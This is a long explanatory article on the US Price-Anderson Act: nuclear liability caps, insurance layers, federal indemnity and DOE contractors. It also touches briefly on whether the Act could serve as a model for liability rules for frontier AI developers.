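# The Price-Anderson Act: nuclear liability protection tied to a licence, and whether it could serve as a model for AI developers

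## The problem the 1957 Act was written to solve

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 United States federal law that determines who pays the public after a nuclear accident, and how much. It requires reactor operators to insure against public liability, meaning legal liability to third parties arising from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation. It also sets a liability cap, which is the most that claimants can collect from all liable parties together for one incident. The original Act backed each reactor with up to $500 million of federal money, but for large power reactors that backing has effectively been gone since 1982. The Act is named after Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, both members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

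### From government monopoly to licensed operators

Before 1954 no private company in the United States could own a power reactor, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian federal agency, a monopoly over nuclear technology. President Eisenhower wanted industry to take part because he thought this would bring nuclear power sooner, but he doubted that companies would do so without large subsidies. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) recounts that Republicans and industry spokesmen argued for private ownership of plants, while many Democrats feared that Congress would give away technology the public had paid for. The debate lasted more than six months and included one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. Eisenhower signed the new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954.

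Private companies could now build, own and operate reactors if they held a licence from the AEC. In March 1953 the National Security Council had adopted a policy that reactor owners would bear the financial risks, "in keeping with normal industrial practice". The AEC's licences for nuclear material also contained a "hold harmless" clause, which left all responsibility with the licensee.

A company that ran a reactor for the AEC could expect protection that a company with its own reactor did not have. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors, traces this protection to the early 1940s, when the Manhattan Engineering District, the War Department body that ran wartime nuclear production, recruited industrial firms to build and run its plants. Those firms could not buy ordinary insurance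 against nuclear hazards, so the government often promised to cover their losses and any claims against them.

### Why companies held back

State law determined what an owner would owe after an accident, and the states differed. Under a negligence rule, an injured person recovers only by showing that the defendant took less care than it should have. Suppose a company stores fireworks in a warehouse beside a village, and the warehouse explodes. Under a negligence rule, the neighbours can collect if they prove, for example, that a worker left a heater running next to the stock. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, even if the fire began with a defect that no inspection could have found. As late as 1966, many states had no strict liability rule that applied to nuclear accidents, according to a report to Congress. Hanson (2021) approved that report in *Response Sheet*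 as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator of civilian reactors.

Whichever rule applied, a large enough accident would cause more damage than the owner could pay for. If the fireworks company has assets of $2 million and the explosion does $10 million of damage, the neighbours are left with $8 million in uncompensated losses. Such a company is called judgment-proof. Because it cannot pay for all the damage it could cause, the prospect of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. According to Brown, Congress understood in 1957 that a very large nuclear accident would probably bankrupt the company responsible and leave the injured without compensation.

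Insurance is the usual answer. In exchange for a yearly premium, an insurer agrees to pay claims up to a stated limit. It can afford this because it collects premiums from many customers, who will not all have accidents in the same year. The fireworks company might pay $20,000 a year for $5 million of cover. Reactors were hard to insure this way because there were very few of them to spread the risk across, the possible loss was enormous, and insurers had almost no record of accidents to base a premium on.

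The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked insurance associations early in 1955 to study the matter. By the first half of 1957 insurers had formed three pools, groups of companies that each take a share of the same risk, and the AEC (1957) described to Congress what they could offer. Existing policies could cover injuries to workers. The pools could raise about $60 million per installation for damage to the plant and another $60 million for claims by the public, which would protect the licensee and anyone else who might be liable. The second sum was more than four times what insurers had provided for any other industry. According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a history of how officials and industry worked out the Act, the insurers believed a catastrophe beyond $60 million lay outside their obligations.

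Utilities and manufacturers did not think this was enough. At a closed Joint Committee seminar in March 1956, they argued that nobody could calculate the limits of possible damage, and that only complete government protection would let private development go forward quickly. The representative of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said his company would build its reactor but would not put fuel rods in it until someone had solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

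These companies stood to gain from federal protection, which is a reason to treat their warnings with some caution. By the spring of 1957, before Congress had passed any such protection, construction was fully under way at Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant and at another plant near Joliet, Illinois. But members of Congress had by then been introducing bills on the subject for about a year, a sign to the industry that some form of relief might be coming. In the Supreme Court's 1978 opinion upholding the Act, Chief Justice Burger wrote that both utilities and makers of reactor components had shown a "categorical unwillingness" in the 1956 and 1957 hearings to take part without a limit on liability.

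### The damage estimate before Congress

How far $60 million might fall short depended on how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission asked scientists and engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory to study this, and it gave their answer to the Joint Committee at hearings in March 1957. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as the Brookhaven report or WASH-740, considers a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor in a typical location. It assumes that the reactor has run for 180 days, long enough for radioactive fission products to build up almost fully in the fuel. It then works through three types of serious accident, using pessimistic values for many of the unknown quantities.

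The estimates ranged from no deaths and about $500,000 in property damage to a worst case of about 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, with deaths as far as 15 miles from the plant and injuries at about 45 miles. Property damage in the worst case reached about $7 billion, mostly because fission products would contaminate land. This was more than a hundred times the liability cover that the pools could offer. But in the large majority of the accidents that the team considered, total losses stayed within a few hundred million dollars, which could still be several times the insurers' limit.

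The estimates of probability were much weaker. Some of the experts the team consulted declined to give a number because they thought a figure for something so uncertain would be meaningless. The others put the chance of a major accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion per year for each large reactor, so the highest estimate was ten thousand times the lowest. The AEC could point to more than 100 reactor-years of regular operation without an injury, but a record that short can hardly confirm odds of 1 in 100,000.

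The AEC estimated that, on the most pessimistic assumptions and with 100 reactors running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was less than 1 in 50 million a year, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. Simple arithmetic reproduces the reactor figure. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident each year, 100 reactors would average one such accident every thousand years. If each accident killed 3,400 people, the average would be 3.4 deaths a year in a country of roughly 170 million, or about 1 in 50 million.

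The same method gives an average property loss of only $70,000 per reactor per year, even if every major accident does $7 billion in damage. A utility could have afforded that. Its problem was that a single accident, however unlikely, could cost more than the company and its insurers had.

The AEC insisted that the study was in no sense a prediction. Congress had only the 1957 figures when it voted. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* repeats those figures and gives higher ones, 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage, for a 1965 update.

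### The bargain of 1957

By 1956 most of those involved agreed that the federal government should back the private insurance, but they disagreed about how. One option was an indemnity, a promise by the government to pay a party's liability for it. In the fireworks case, the village council might want the warehouse's jobs badly enough to promise to pay the neighbours' claims itself. Unlike an insurer, the council would have no pool of similar warehouses and no premiums set to match the danger. *Atomic Energy*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, makes the same distinction when it describes the AEC's role under the Act as to "indemnify (not insure)".

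The AEC's staff wanted an indemnity with no upper limit. They argued that nobody had a sound basis for choosing a figure, and that a limit might leave the public short after a bad accident and invite a constitutional challenge. Senator Anderson thought Congress would never approve an unlimited indemnity, and he told the industry that if it rejected $500 million it might get nothing. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had proposed that figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, he had no hard evidence of what a realistic amount would be.

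Anderson's plan joined the indemnity to a liability cap. A cap on the fireworks warehouse might say that the neighbours can collect no more than $6 million in total from the company, its suppliers and anyone else at fault. If the damage comes to $10 million, the neighbours bear the other $4 million. For a reactor the sum ran as follows:

- private insurers would pay the first $60 million of public claims;
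- the federal government would pay up to $500 million more;
- the liability of everyone involved would stop at the total, $560 million.

Anything above that would need special legislation. The worst case in the Brookhaven report was more than twelve times the cap.

The Joint Committee reported a first bill to Congress in 1956, but that Congress took no further action. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, the House passed a second bill on 1 July 1957 and the Senate passed it on 16 August, with little controversy or discussion. It became law on 2 September as section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act.

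According to the report that Hanson approved, the Act was meant to assure the public of adequate funds to meet its claims after a catastrophic accident, and to remove the deterrent that enormous liability claims posed to private companies. Discussion had centred on protecting the industry until March 1956, when lawyers at Columbia University argued, in a study for an industry group called the Atomic Industrial Forum, that the AEC's duty towards public health and safety should include compensation for people harmed by the atomic programme.

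Compulsory insurance and the indemnity help both the companies and the public, because they cover claims that a bankrupt utility could not have paid. The cap on liability protects the companies, and in a large enough accident it would reduce what the injured receive. Its defenders could answer that without the cap there would have been no reactors and no compensation fund, which is plausible if one believes what the companies told Congress.

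Like any protection against loss, the bargain also carried a risk of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a fireworks company might dismiss its night watchman once it has bought insurance. Under the 1957 terms, a reactor owner that had paid its premium and federal fee risked almost none of its own money on claims from the public, though it could still lose the plant in an accident.

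### Later amendments and the comparison with AI

Congress has returned to the Act many times. Brown counts at least fifteen amendments up to 2021, of which four matter most here, and a further extension followed in 2024:

- 1966: Congress required operators and others under the Act's protection to waive most legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a release that the regulator finds severe enough.
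- 1975: it added retrospective premiums, payments that the owners of large reactors owe only after an accident too big for the private insurance, and so began to phase out the federal indemnity for those reactors.
- 1988: it raised the cap for an accident at a power plant from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion.
- 2005: it extended the Act to the end of 2025 and set a separate limit of $10 billion for contractors of the Department of Energy.
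- 2024: it extended the authority to cover newly licensed reactors to 31 December 2065, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes in an account that puts the present cap at about $16.3 billion.

People who write about AI liability compare frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, with the reactor builders of the 1950s. In their view, both are private industries whose worst accident could cost more than any company owns or any insurer will cover, with few past losses on which to base premiums. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because utilities told Congress that they would not load fuel without protection, whereas AI developers have gone ahead without any comparable scheme.

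## The liability cap and who pays beneath it

In 1957 the cap was a fixed sum. For large reactors, it now equals the most that the nuclear industry's own arrangements can raise for one accident, about $16.3 billion, so it changes with the insurance market, inflation and the number of reactors.

### Two layers of private money

The owner of a large reactor, which here means one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, must buy the most liability insurance that companies will sell for the site. Every commercial reactor now running in the United States is that large. This insurance is the primary layer, and it provides $500 million per site regardless of the number of reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. The average premium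 for a one-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

If claims from an accident exceed the $500 million covered by the reactor's insurance, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess. Each owner, including the one whose reactor had the accident, pays an equal share per reactor, up to about $158 million. These payments are the retrospective premiums that Congress introduced in 1975, and together they form the secondary layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this layer as containing about $15 billion, but the owners keep the money until an accident makes it due.

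Ninety-five reactors take part: 94 that are in operation, and Unit 1 of the San Onofre plant in California, which no longer runs. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each owner also owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service reaches its total in these steps:

- $158.0 million × 95 reactors = about $15.0 billion;
- adding $500 million of site insurance = about $15.5 billion;
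- adding the surcharge, $7.9 million × 95 = about $750 million, brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

A reactor's owner owes at most $24.7 million in retrospective premiums in a year, so the owners of all 95 reactors together pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full $158 million for each reactor takes more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but it could also delay payments to the public.

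The secondary layer depends on reactor owners being able to pay. The 2021 report to Congress that Hanson approved estimated from company accounts that a sample of owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. Smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle to pay more. Those accounts came from ordinary years, but after a severe accident a regulator might shut similar reactors for months, and their owners would owe premiums while earning less.

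The cap's real value has also varied. In 2019 dollars, the original 1957 cap of $560 million was worth about $5 billion. By 1982, inflation had reduced the value of the unchanged cap to about $1.5 billion. The 1988 amendments raised it to the equivalent of almost $16 billion. It has since fallen somewhat because plant closures cut the number of operating reactors in the United States from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. At present rates, each reactor that leaves the scheme reduces the possible compensation by about $166 million.

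### Three accidents

The table divides the public's claims from three accidents at one reactor among those who would pay. For simplicity it leaves out legal costs.

| | $70 million accident | $5 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the site | $70 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of the 95 reactors, retrospective premiums | nothing | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
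| Owners of the 95 reactors, surcharge | nothing | nothing | $0.75 billion |
| No one, unless Congress acts | nothing | nothing | $83.7 billion |
| Bill per reactor | nothing | $47.4 million | $165.9 million |
| Time to collect from owners | none | about two years | more than six years |

In the $70 million accident, the site's insurers pay the full amount and no other reactor owner contributes. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, was about this size. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, insurance adjusters advanced them money for living expenses. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action by residents for economic loss. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

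The insurers paid about $71 million in all. According to the report that Hanson approved, $42 million went to claims and $29 million to expenses. The 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper gave a much higher figure for damage payments, $151 million, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The 2025 edition uses the NRC's $71 million. The $71 million figure seems safer because it comes with a breakdown and fits the records of American Nuclear Insurers, which had paid about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents of every kind by the end of 2018. No US accident has reached the secondary layer.

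Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years. This was not public liability, because the Act excludes damage to the plant's own property. The NRC now requires owners to carry separate insurance of at least $1.06 billion for that work.

A $5 billion accident would use up the site's insurance, and reactor owners would share the remaining $4.5 billion. Each would owe $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and about $22.7 million in the second. The company whose reactor failed would owe the same amount per reactor as the others.

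In the $100 billion accident, the owners would pay the annual maximum for six years and the rest of what they owed in the seventh. An international treaty on nuclear damage could add at most about $57 million, which would hardly change the result. If a court divided the $16.3 billion in proportion to losses, each claimant would receive about 16 cents on the dollar. Homeowners could not claim the remainder from their own insurers, because property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

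The Act also limits early payments so that the first claimants don't empty the fund. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments stop at 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, until the court approves a plan for the rest. The plan must set aside money for injuries, for property damage and for illnesses that may appear only years later. A court could make this finding while damage estimates were still rough, so payments might be delayed even after an accident that turned out to cost $5 billion, well below the cap.

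### Channelling, and what lenders want from it

Many companies help to build and run a reactor, and the maker of a faulty valve could face claims far larger than its assets. The Act therefore channels the duty to pay to the operator, whoever else was at fault. The same insurance and retrospective premiums cover anyone who is legally liable, whatever their connection with the plant. In the fireworks case, the warehouse company's policy would pay the neighbours even if the firm that installed the sprinklers was at fault. At Three Mile Island the protection covered the owners and every company that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance or equipment. Someone who has suffered a loss can therefore claim from the operator without first working out which of these firms caused it.

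Under American law, people can still sue a supplier, but the fund pays what the supplier owes. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Japanese law protects suppliers and lenders more by making the operator alone liable, which is called legal channelling.

In 2026 this difference held up a $40 billion plan to build small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama with Japanese money. Japan had agreed to the project in March as part of a pledge to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The Financial Times reported the dispute on 23 July, and the opening of its article appears in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). Four people familiar with the talks told the newspaper that Japan feared its lenders might be liable for a meltdown in the United States. The US Commerce Department had given verbal assurances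 that the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation and other Japanese institutions would bear no liability, but nobody had put that promise into legal form, which could take months or years.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that Japanese negotiators insisted on settling the question before the United States asked for any money for the reactors. 최's *일본의 美 원전사업 제자리...사고시 책임 범위 놓고 공회전* quotes one of them as saying that Japan was not legally excluded from liability and could not be. The Commerce Department replied that Japan had never asked for a written assurance, and that three of the department's lawyers had given Japanese officials a written explanation on 15 July. UDN's *核災責任誰扛？* reports that the department's spokesman also argued that Japan would only finance the reactors, which would stand on federal land and belong entirely to the US government.

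More parties can be sued over a nuclear accident in the United States than in Japan, but it is misleading to explain the dispute, as several of these accounts do, by saying that the United States spreads financial responsibility over more parties. If a court held a Japanese bank liable for an accident at a plant covered by the Act, the plant's protection would also cover the bank. The bank would benefit from the cap too, because the cap limits the combined liability of everyone the Act protects.

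The lenders' concern still has some basis. *La palabra dada y la letra escrita*, an opinion article in Perfil, says that under the American rule, unlike the Japanese one, a bank that is covered may still have to defend a lawsuit. It adds that no court has yet ruled on a case involving a foreign bank that finances a federal nuclear project, and that each party's protection would depend on the wording of a contract.

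Liability was probably a real obstacle and not just a bargaining position. In August the same Japanese bank agreed to lend $1.54 billion for gas-fired power plants from the same batch of projects, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects*. But any lender would also be cautious about small modular reactors because no company in the West has yet run one commercially.

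### What a claimant must prove

Claimants must show that someone is legally liable to them before they can be paid from the fund. What they must prove depends on how severe the release was.

The rules are most generous to claimants after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The NRC declares one only if it finds that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation has escaped from the site and that this has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage to people or property outside. Under the waiver of defences that Congress added in 1966, the operator and everyone else the Act protects then cannot argue that they were careful, that the victim was careless, or that they have immunity as a charity or public body. They also cannot object that a lawsuit came too late if the claimant sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause.

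Claimants would still have to show that they suffered harm, that the radioactive release caused it, and how much it cost them. Someone who develops cancer 15 years later may find the cause very hard to prove, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks the same as one with another cause.

NRC regulations in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) make the waiver a term of the standard insurance policy and indemnity agreements. Congress introduced the waiver in *Public Law 89-645* (1966), which also allows emergency payments to victims without any admission of liability. Victims who accept these payments do not have to give up further claims.

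The NRC did not declare Three Mile Island an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The accident had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public, according to the report that Hanson approved. The waiver therefore never applied, and the defendants could still argue that they had taken enough care. The insurers' payments to evacuated families did not depend on the waiver.

The Act therefore does not always impose strict liability. Devanney writes in *The Price Anderson Suicide Pact* that liability is "no fault" and that the Act allows no punitive claims, but he is discussing a release on the scale of Fukushima, where the NRC would very likely declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and fault would no longer matter. After a smaller release, defendants can dispute both whether they were at fault and how much care the law required of them. Almost all states have now adopted strict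 liability rules with a similar effect, so many claimants would not need to prove negligence, but that advantage would come from state law and could vary between states.

Devanney's remark about punitive claims is also too simple. Punitive damages are sums that a court awards to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. The Act restricts them, but federal district courts have disagreed about how far. The broad reading bars punitive damages against any defendant who has an indemnity agreement with the government, while the narrow reading bars them only where the government would end up paying. A narrow ban would seldom protect the owners of large reactors, because the government no longer pays claims for those reactors in most circumstances. In 2021 the NRC asked Congress to say which reading it intended.

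Since 1988, the federal district court for the area where the accident happened has been able to hear all the claims, and a defendant or the NRC can have cases moved there from state courts and other federal courts. A single judge can then see the total and divide a limited fund, which would be difficult with lawsuits spread over several states. Three federal appeals courts have upheld this arrangement against constitutional challenges.

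### Above the cap

In 1975 Congress promised to review any accident whose claims exceed the cap and to take whatever action it thought necessary to protect the public. In 1988 it described the goal as "full and prompt compensation" and set out a procedure. The NRC must survey the causes and extent of the damage. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the losses, proposals for finding more money, and one or more compensation plans.

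The Act does not specify a sum or a source of funds, and Congress would still have to vote. It could pay everything, pay part, or charge the industry more. The report that Hanson approved states that the provision is neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. In the $100 billion accident, victims could ask Congress for the remaining $83.7 billion, but the Act would not give them a right to it.

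In the 1970s, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that this was not enough. Together with an environmental group and a labour union, they claimed that the cap violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which bars the government from arbitrarily taking away people's rights or property. They argued that they would lose the right to full damages and get nothing adequate in return. A federal district court agreed. It held that the cap had no rational connection to the losses an accident might cause, and that it would encourage carelessness.

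The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* lists the case as the leading one among 217 court decisions applying the section. Chief Justice Burger's opinion treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless the legislature acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The Court found that limiting liability was a rational way to get private companies to build reactors, as Congress wanted. It acknowledged that any figure involved some guesswork, but accepted $560 million because experts thought a larger loss was unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

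The Court found that the Act offered something in exchange for the right to sue, without deciding whether the Constitution requires Congress to do so. Without the Act, the neighbours might have had to prove negligence against a company that the accident had already bankrupted. The Act gave them an assured fund, a waiver of defences after a severe accident and the commitment from Congress. The reasoning is persuasive for losses somewhat above the cap. For a loss many times larger, it depends heavily on that commitment, and the ruling did not compel any future Congress to pay.

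The Fukushima Daiichi disaster of 2011, in which an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three Japanese reactors, gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Estimates of its cost differ widely:

- The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion.
- The report that Hanson approved gives more than $200 billion, in 2011 dollars.
- The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion in 2019, or $315 billion to $728 billion, according to Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies.

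The $90 billion and $200 billion figures differ largely because they include different costs. The larger one resembles an estimate in the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), which put the accident's total cost at possibly more than ¥20 trillion, then about $200 billion. Such a total includes work on the wrecked plant as well as payments to the public. Compensation alone had reached about ¥6 trillion ($54 billion) when the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) compared it with the ¥120 billion of cover that Japanese law required.

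Exchange rates also make the dollar figures hard to compare. News reports in 2026 put decommissioning and compensation at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $144 billion. At the rate of roughly ¥100 to the dollar that the National Academies used, the same sum would be $234 billion.

The lower figure, $90 billion, is the better one to compare with the American cap, because public liability excludes damage to the plant itself. It is about five and a half times the $16.3 billion available for one incident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because it counts the secondary layer once for each reactor. That limit is still little more than half of $90 billion, and if a court treated the three releases as a single incident, the limit would stay at $16.3 billion.

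The plants' own risk studies include accidents that would exceed the cap, even though American reactors differ from those at Fukushima and the NRC has required further safety measures since 2011. When owners applied to renew their licences, they estimated the offsite costs of the most extreme accident they had modelled. These estimates ran from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, according to the report that Hanson approved. The report also put the probability of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together. Most such accidents would probably cost the public far less than the extreme cases, as Three Mile Island did. But after an accident at the top of the range, victims would depend on Congress for about $40 billion.

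## Federal indemnity and who receives it

The federal indemnity of 1957 no longer covers the owners of large reactors, but it still covers universities, some federal agencies and the owners of small reactors. The largest indemnity goes to companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons and research work of the Atomic Energy Commission. It covers up to about $16.6 billion per accident, slightly more than the cap for a large reactor.

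### Cap, indemnity and promise

Suppose the fireworks company has $6 million of insurance and its warehouse does $10 million of damage. If the company's liability is capped at $6 million, the neighbours bear the remaining $4 million, whereas under an indemnity the village's taxpayers pay it. If the company has a cap and the council has only promised to consider helping, nobody knows who will bear the $4 million until the council votes.

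The company pays nothing beyond its insurance in any of these cases, so the arrangements look much the same to its owners. That is probably why people often confuse them. For the neighbours and the taxpayers, however, the arrangements differ by $4 million.

The owners of large reactors had a cap and an indemnity in 1957, and now have a cap and a promise.

### How the indemnity for large reactors ended

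Congress began to shrink the indemnity in 1965, when insurers were preparing to offer more than $60 million of cover. It decided that every extra dollar of required insurance would replace a dollar of federal money, so the cap stayed at $560 million. In 1975 it applied the same rule to the retrospective premiums, a much larger source of money, and set them at up to $5 million per large reactor.

Each new reactor therefore reduced the government's potential payment by $5 million. The table shows this effect with site insurance at $160 million, the amount available in both 1979 and 1982.

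| Large reactors | Retrospective premiums | Site insurance | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $200 million | $160 million | $200 million | $560 million |
| 60 | $300 million | $160 million | $100 million | $560 million |
| 80 | $400 million | $160 million | nothing | $560 million |
| 111 | $555 million | $160 million | nothing | $715 million |

When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private money alone reached $560 million. Each additional reactor then raised the cap by $5 million. The last row matches the cap of about $715 million that applied just before Congress raised it in 1988.

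Taxpayers gained most from this change. An accident that did $560 million of damage would have cost them $500 million under the 1957 terms and nothing after November 1982. Victims gained nothing before that date, because the money from reactor owners only replaced federal money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress that its indemnity obligations for large operating reactors "have effectively been eliminated" since 1982. The Congressional Research Service appears to disagree, writing in its 2025 paper that the NRC "indemnifies (protects)" reactor licensees against damage awards above the cap.

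The Congressional Research Service agrees with the NRC that Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, which would not be necessary if the NRC had a real duty to pay. In the Service's paper, "indemnifies" seems to mean that the cap protects the owner from claims above it. In the stricter sense of a government promise to pay, the NRC's account is correct.

The NRC's wording also refers only to operating reactors. By 2021 the NRC had been exempting owners from some insurance requirements while they dismantled closed plants. According to the report that Hanson approved, NRC staff had also proposed a rule that would let these owners carry $100 million of insurance and leave the secondary layer. Such a plant would have less than $560 million of private money behind it, so the government could again owe up to $460 million. This is probably one of the "certain scenarios" in which,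 according to the same report, a federal indemnity for large reactors remains.

Congress could also restore the indemnity for operating reactors. At a hearing in January 2002, senators and witnesses questioned whether the cap was high enough. The report that Hanson approved describes a new indemnity as one way to raise more money without charging the industry, but the NRC did not recommend it. The 1957 indemnity of $500 million would cover only half of one per cent of the damage from a $100 billion accident.

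### Small reactors, universities and federal agencies

A reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity is not part of the secondary layer. The owner of a small power reactor buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays any claims above that until the total reaches $560 million. If the owner has to buy the full $74 million, the government covers up to $486 million.

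The NRC sets the required insurance with a formula that includes the reactor's capacity and the number of people nearby. The weight given to each person falls roughly with the square of their distance from the reactor, so a town of 10,000 people two miles away adds about as much as a city of 40,000 four miles away.

Although its owner has federal money behind it, a small reactor offers the public less protection than a large one. Suppose each has an accident that does $1 billion of damage:

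- At the small reactor, insurers pay $74 million and taxpayers pay $486 million. The victims go without the other $440 million unless Congress acts.
- At the large reactor, insurers pay $500 million and the owners of all 95 large reactors share the other $500 million, at about $5.3 million per reactor. The victims receive everything.

Requiring less insurance for reactors below 100 megawatts made sense when small reactors were mostly experimental. It makes less sense for small modular reactors, which a company can install in groups. NuScale, an American developer, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Six would generate 462 megawatts together, but because each is below 100 megawatts, a single insurance policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant.

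If each of the six reactors generated 120 megawatts, the plant would fall under the rules for large reactors. It would get no federal indemnity, and its owner would share the cost of serious accidents at other plants. For those payments, the Act counts a group of reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each as one reactor if they generate no more than 1,300 megawatts together. The owner would therefore owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, instead of up to $995.6 million for six separate large reactors. The NRC has been studying whether to require more coverage for reactors below 100 megawatts.

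Many state universities could not meet the Act's requirements because they were immune from lawsuits and had no authority to waive that immunity or to pay insurance premiums. In 1958 Congress exempted nonprofit educational institutions from carrying insurance. The federal government indemnifies them for claims above $250,000, up to $500 million, and it pays even if the university would be immune. Some universities have bought insurance for the first $250,000.

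A federal agency that holds an NRC licence needs no insurance, and the indemnity covers claims from the first dollar up to $500 million. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute has a reactor licensed this way, according to a brief that Ponangi and Lutz wrote for a group that promotes advanced reactors (*U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, 2025).

The table compares these arrangements with those for large reactors and for the Department of Energy's contractors.

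| Who runs the site | What private money or the operator pays first | Federal indemnity above that |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a large operating reactor | about $16.3 billion | effectively nothing |
| Owner of a small power reactor with the maximum insurance | $74 million | up to $486 million |
| Plutonium processing plant | $200 million | up to $360 million |
| Nonprofit university | $250,000 | up to $500 million |
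| Federal agency with an NRC licence | nothing | up to $500 million |
| Department of Energy contractor | normally nothing | up to about $16.6 billion |

The Act covers spent fuel that a company stores in casks at a reactor site under the reactor's licence. A company that stores the same kind of fuel elsewhere under a separate storage licence gets no indemnity, and its liability has no limit. The NRC's staff have acknowledged that there is little technical difference between the two kinds of storage. A company's protection here therefore depends on its type of licence and hardly at all on the danger to the public.

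### What licensees pay for the indemnity

Licensees pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a yearly fee for their indemnity. Under the NRC's rules, the fee depends on how much heat the licence allows the reactor to produce and on the size of the indemnity. For indemnities from $1 million to $99 million, the lowest band, the rate is $6 per thousand kilowatts of heat. No reactor pays less than $100.

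For example, a reactor licensed to produce 200,000 kilowatts of heat would pay $1,200 a year in that band. A small power reactor needs a larger indemnity and so falls in a higher band, but even at ten times the lowest rate, its fee would be only $12,000 a year. Private insurance for a site with one large reactor costs about $1.1 million a year.

Part of that gap is reasonable. A large reactor contains far more radioactive material, and insurers pay the first claims after any accident, while the government pays only once the insurance has run out. But owners pay the same fee for two reactors with the same power and insurance, even if one has an older design and a long record of safety violations. Making a reactor safer therefore does not lower its fee, whereas it would under the risk-based fees that some writers propose for AI developers.

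### The Department of Energy's contractors

The federal government hires companies to do most of its own nuclear work, such as making weapons, running laboratories and cleaning up old sites. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which includes Jacobs Technology and the reactor maker Westinghouse, said that all its members were then working under contracts or subcontracts that carried the indemnity.

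The terms are much more generous than those for licensed reactors. According to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021), the indemnity covers all work under the department's contracts that might cause a nuclear incident in the United States. It is mandatory and does not depend on available funds. For victims of a reactor accident, Congress has promised only to consider relief, which would be optional and depend on available funds.

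The indemnity also protects subcontractors and suppliers, and it covers accidents while nuclear material is being transported. The Department charges no fee for it and does not normally require, or even allow, contractors to buy insurance against public liability for nuclear accidents.

The indemnity covers a contractor's entire liability, so it equals the liability cap. Congress set both at $500 million in 1957 and raised them sharply in 1988. Brown puts the new figure at about $7.3 billion, while the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) gives $9.43 billion. Brown's figure is probably right for 1988, since it matches the cap Congress set for power plants at the same time. The Department's may include later increases. The limit became $10 billion in 2005 and rises with inflation every five years. The 2023 adjustment brought it to $16.6 billion.

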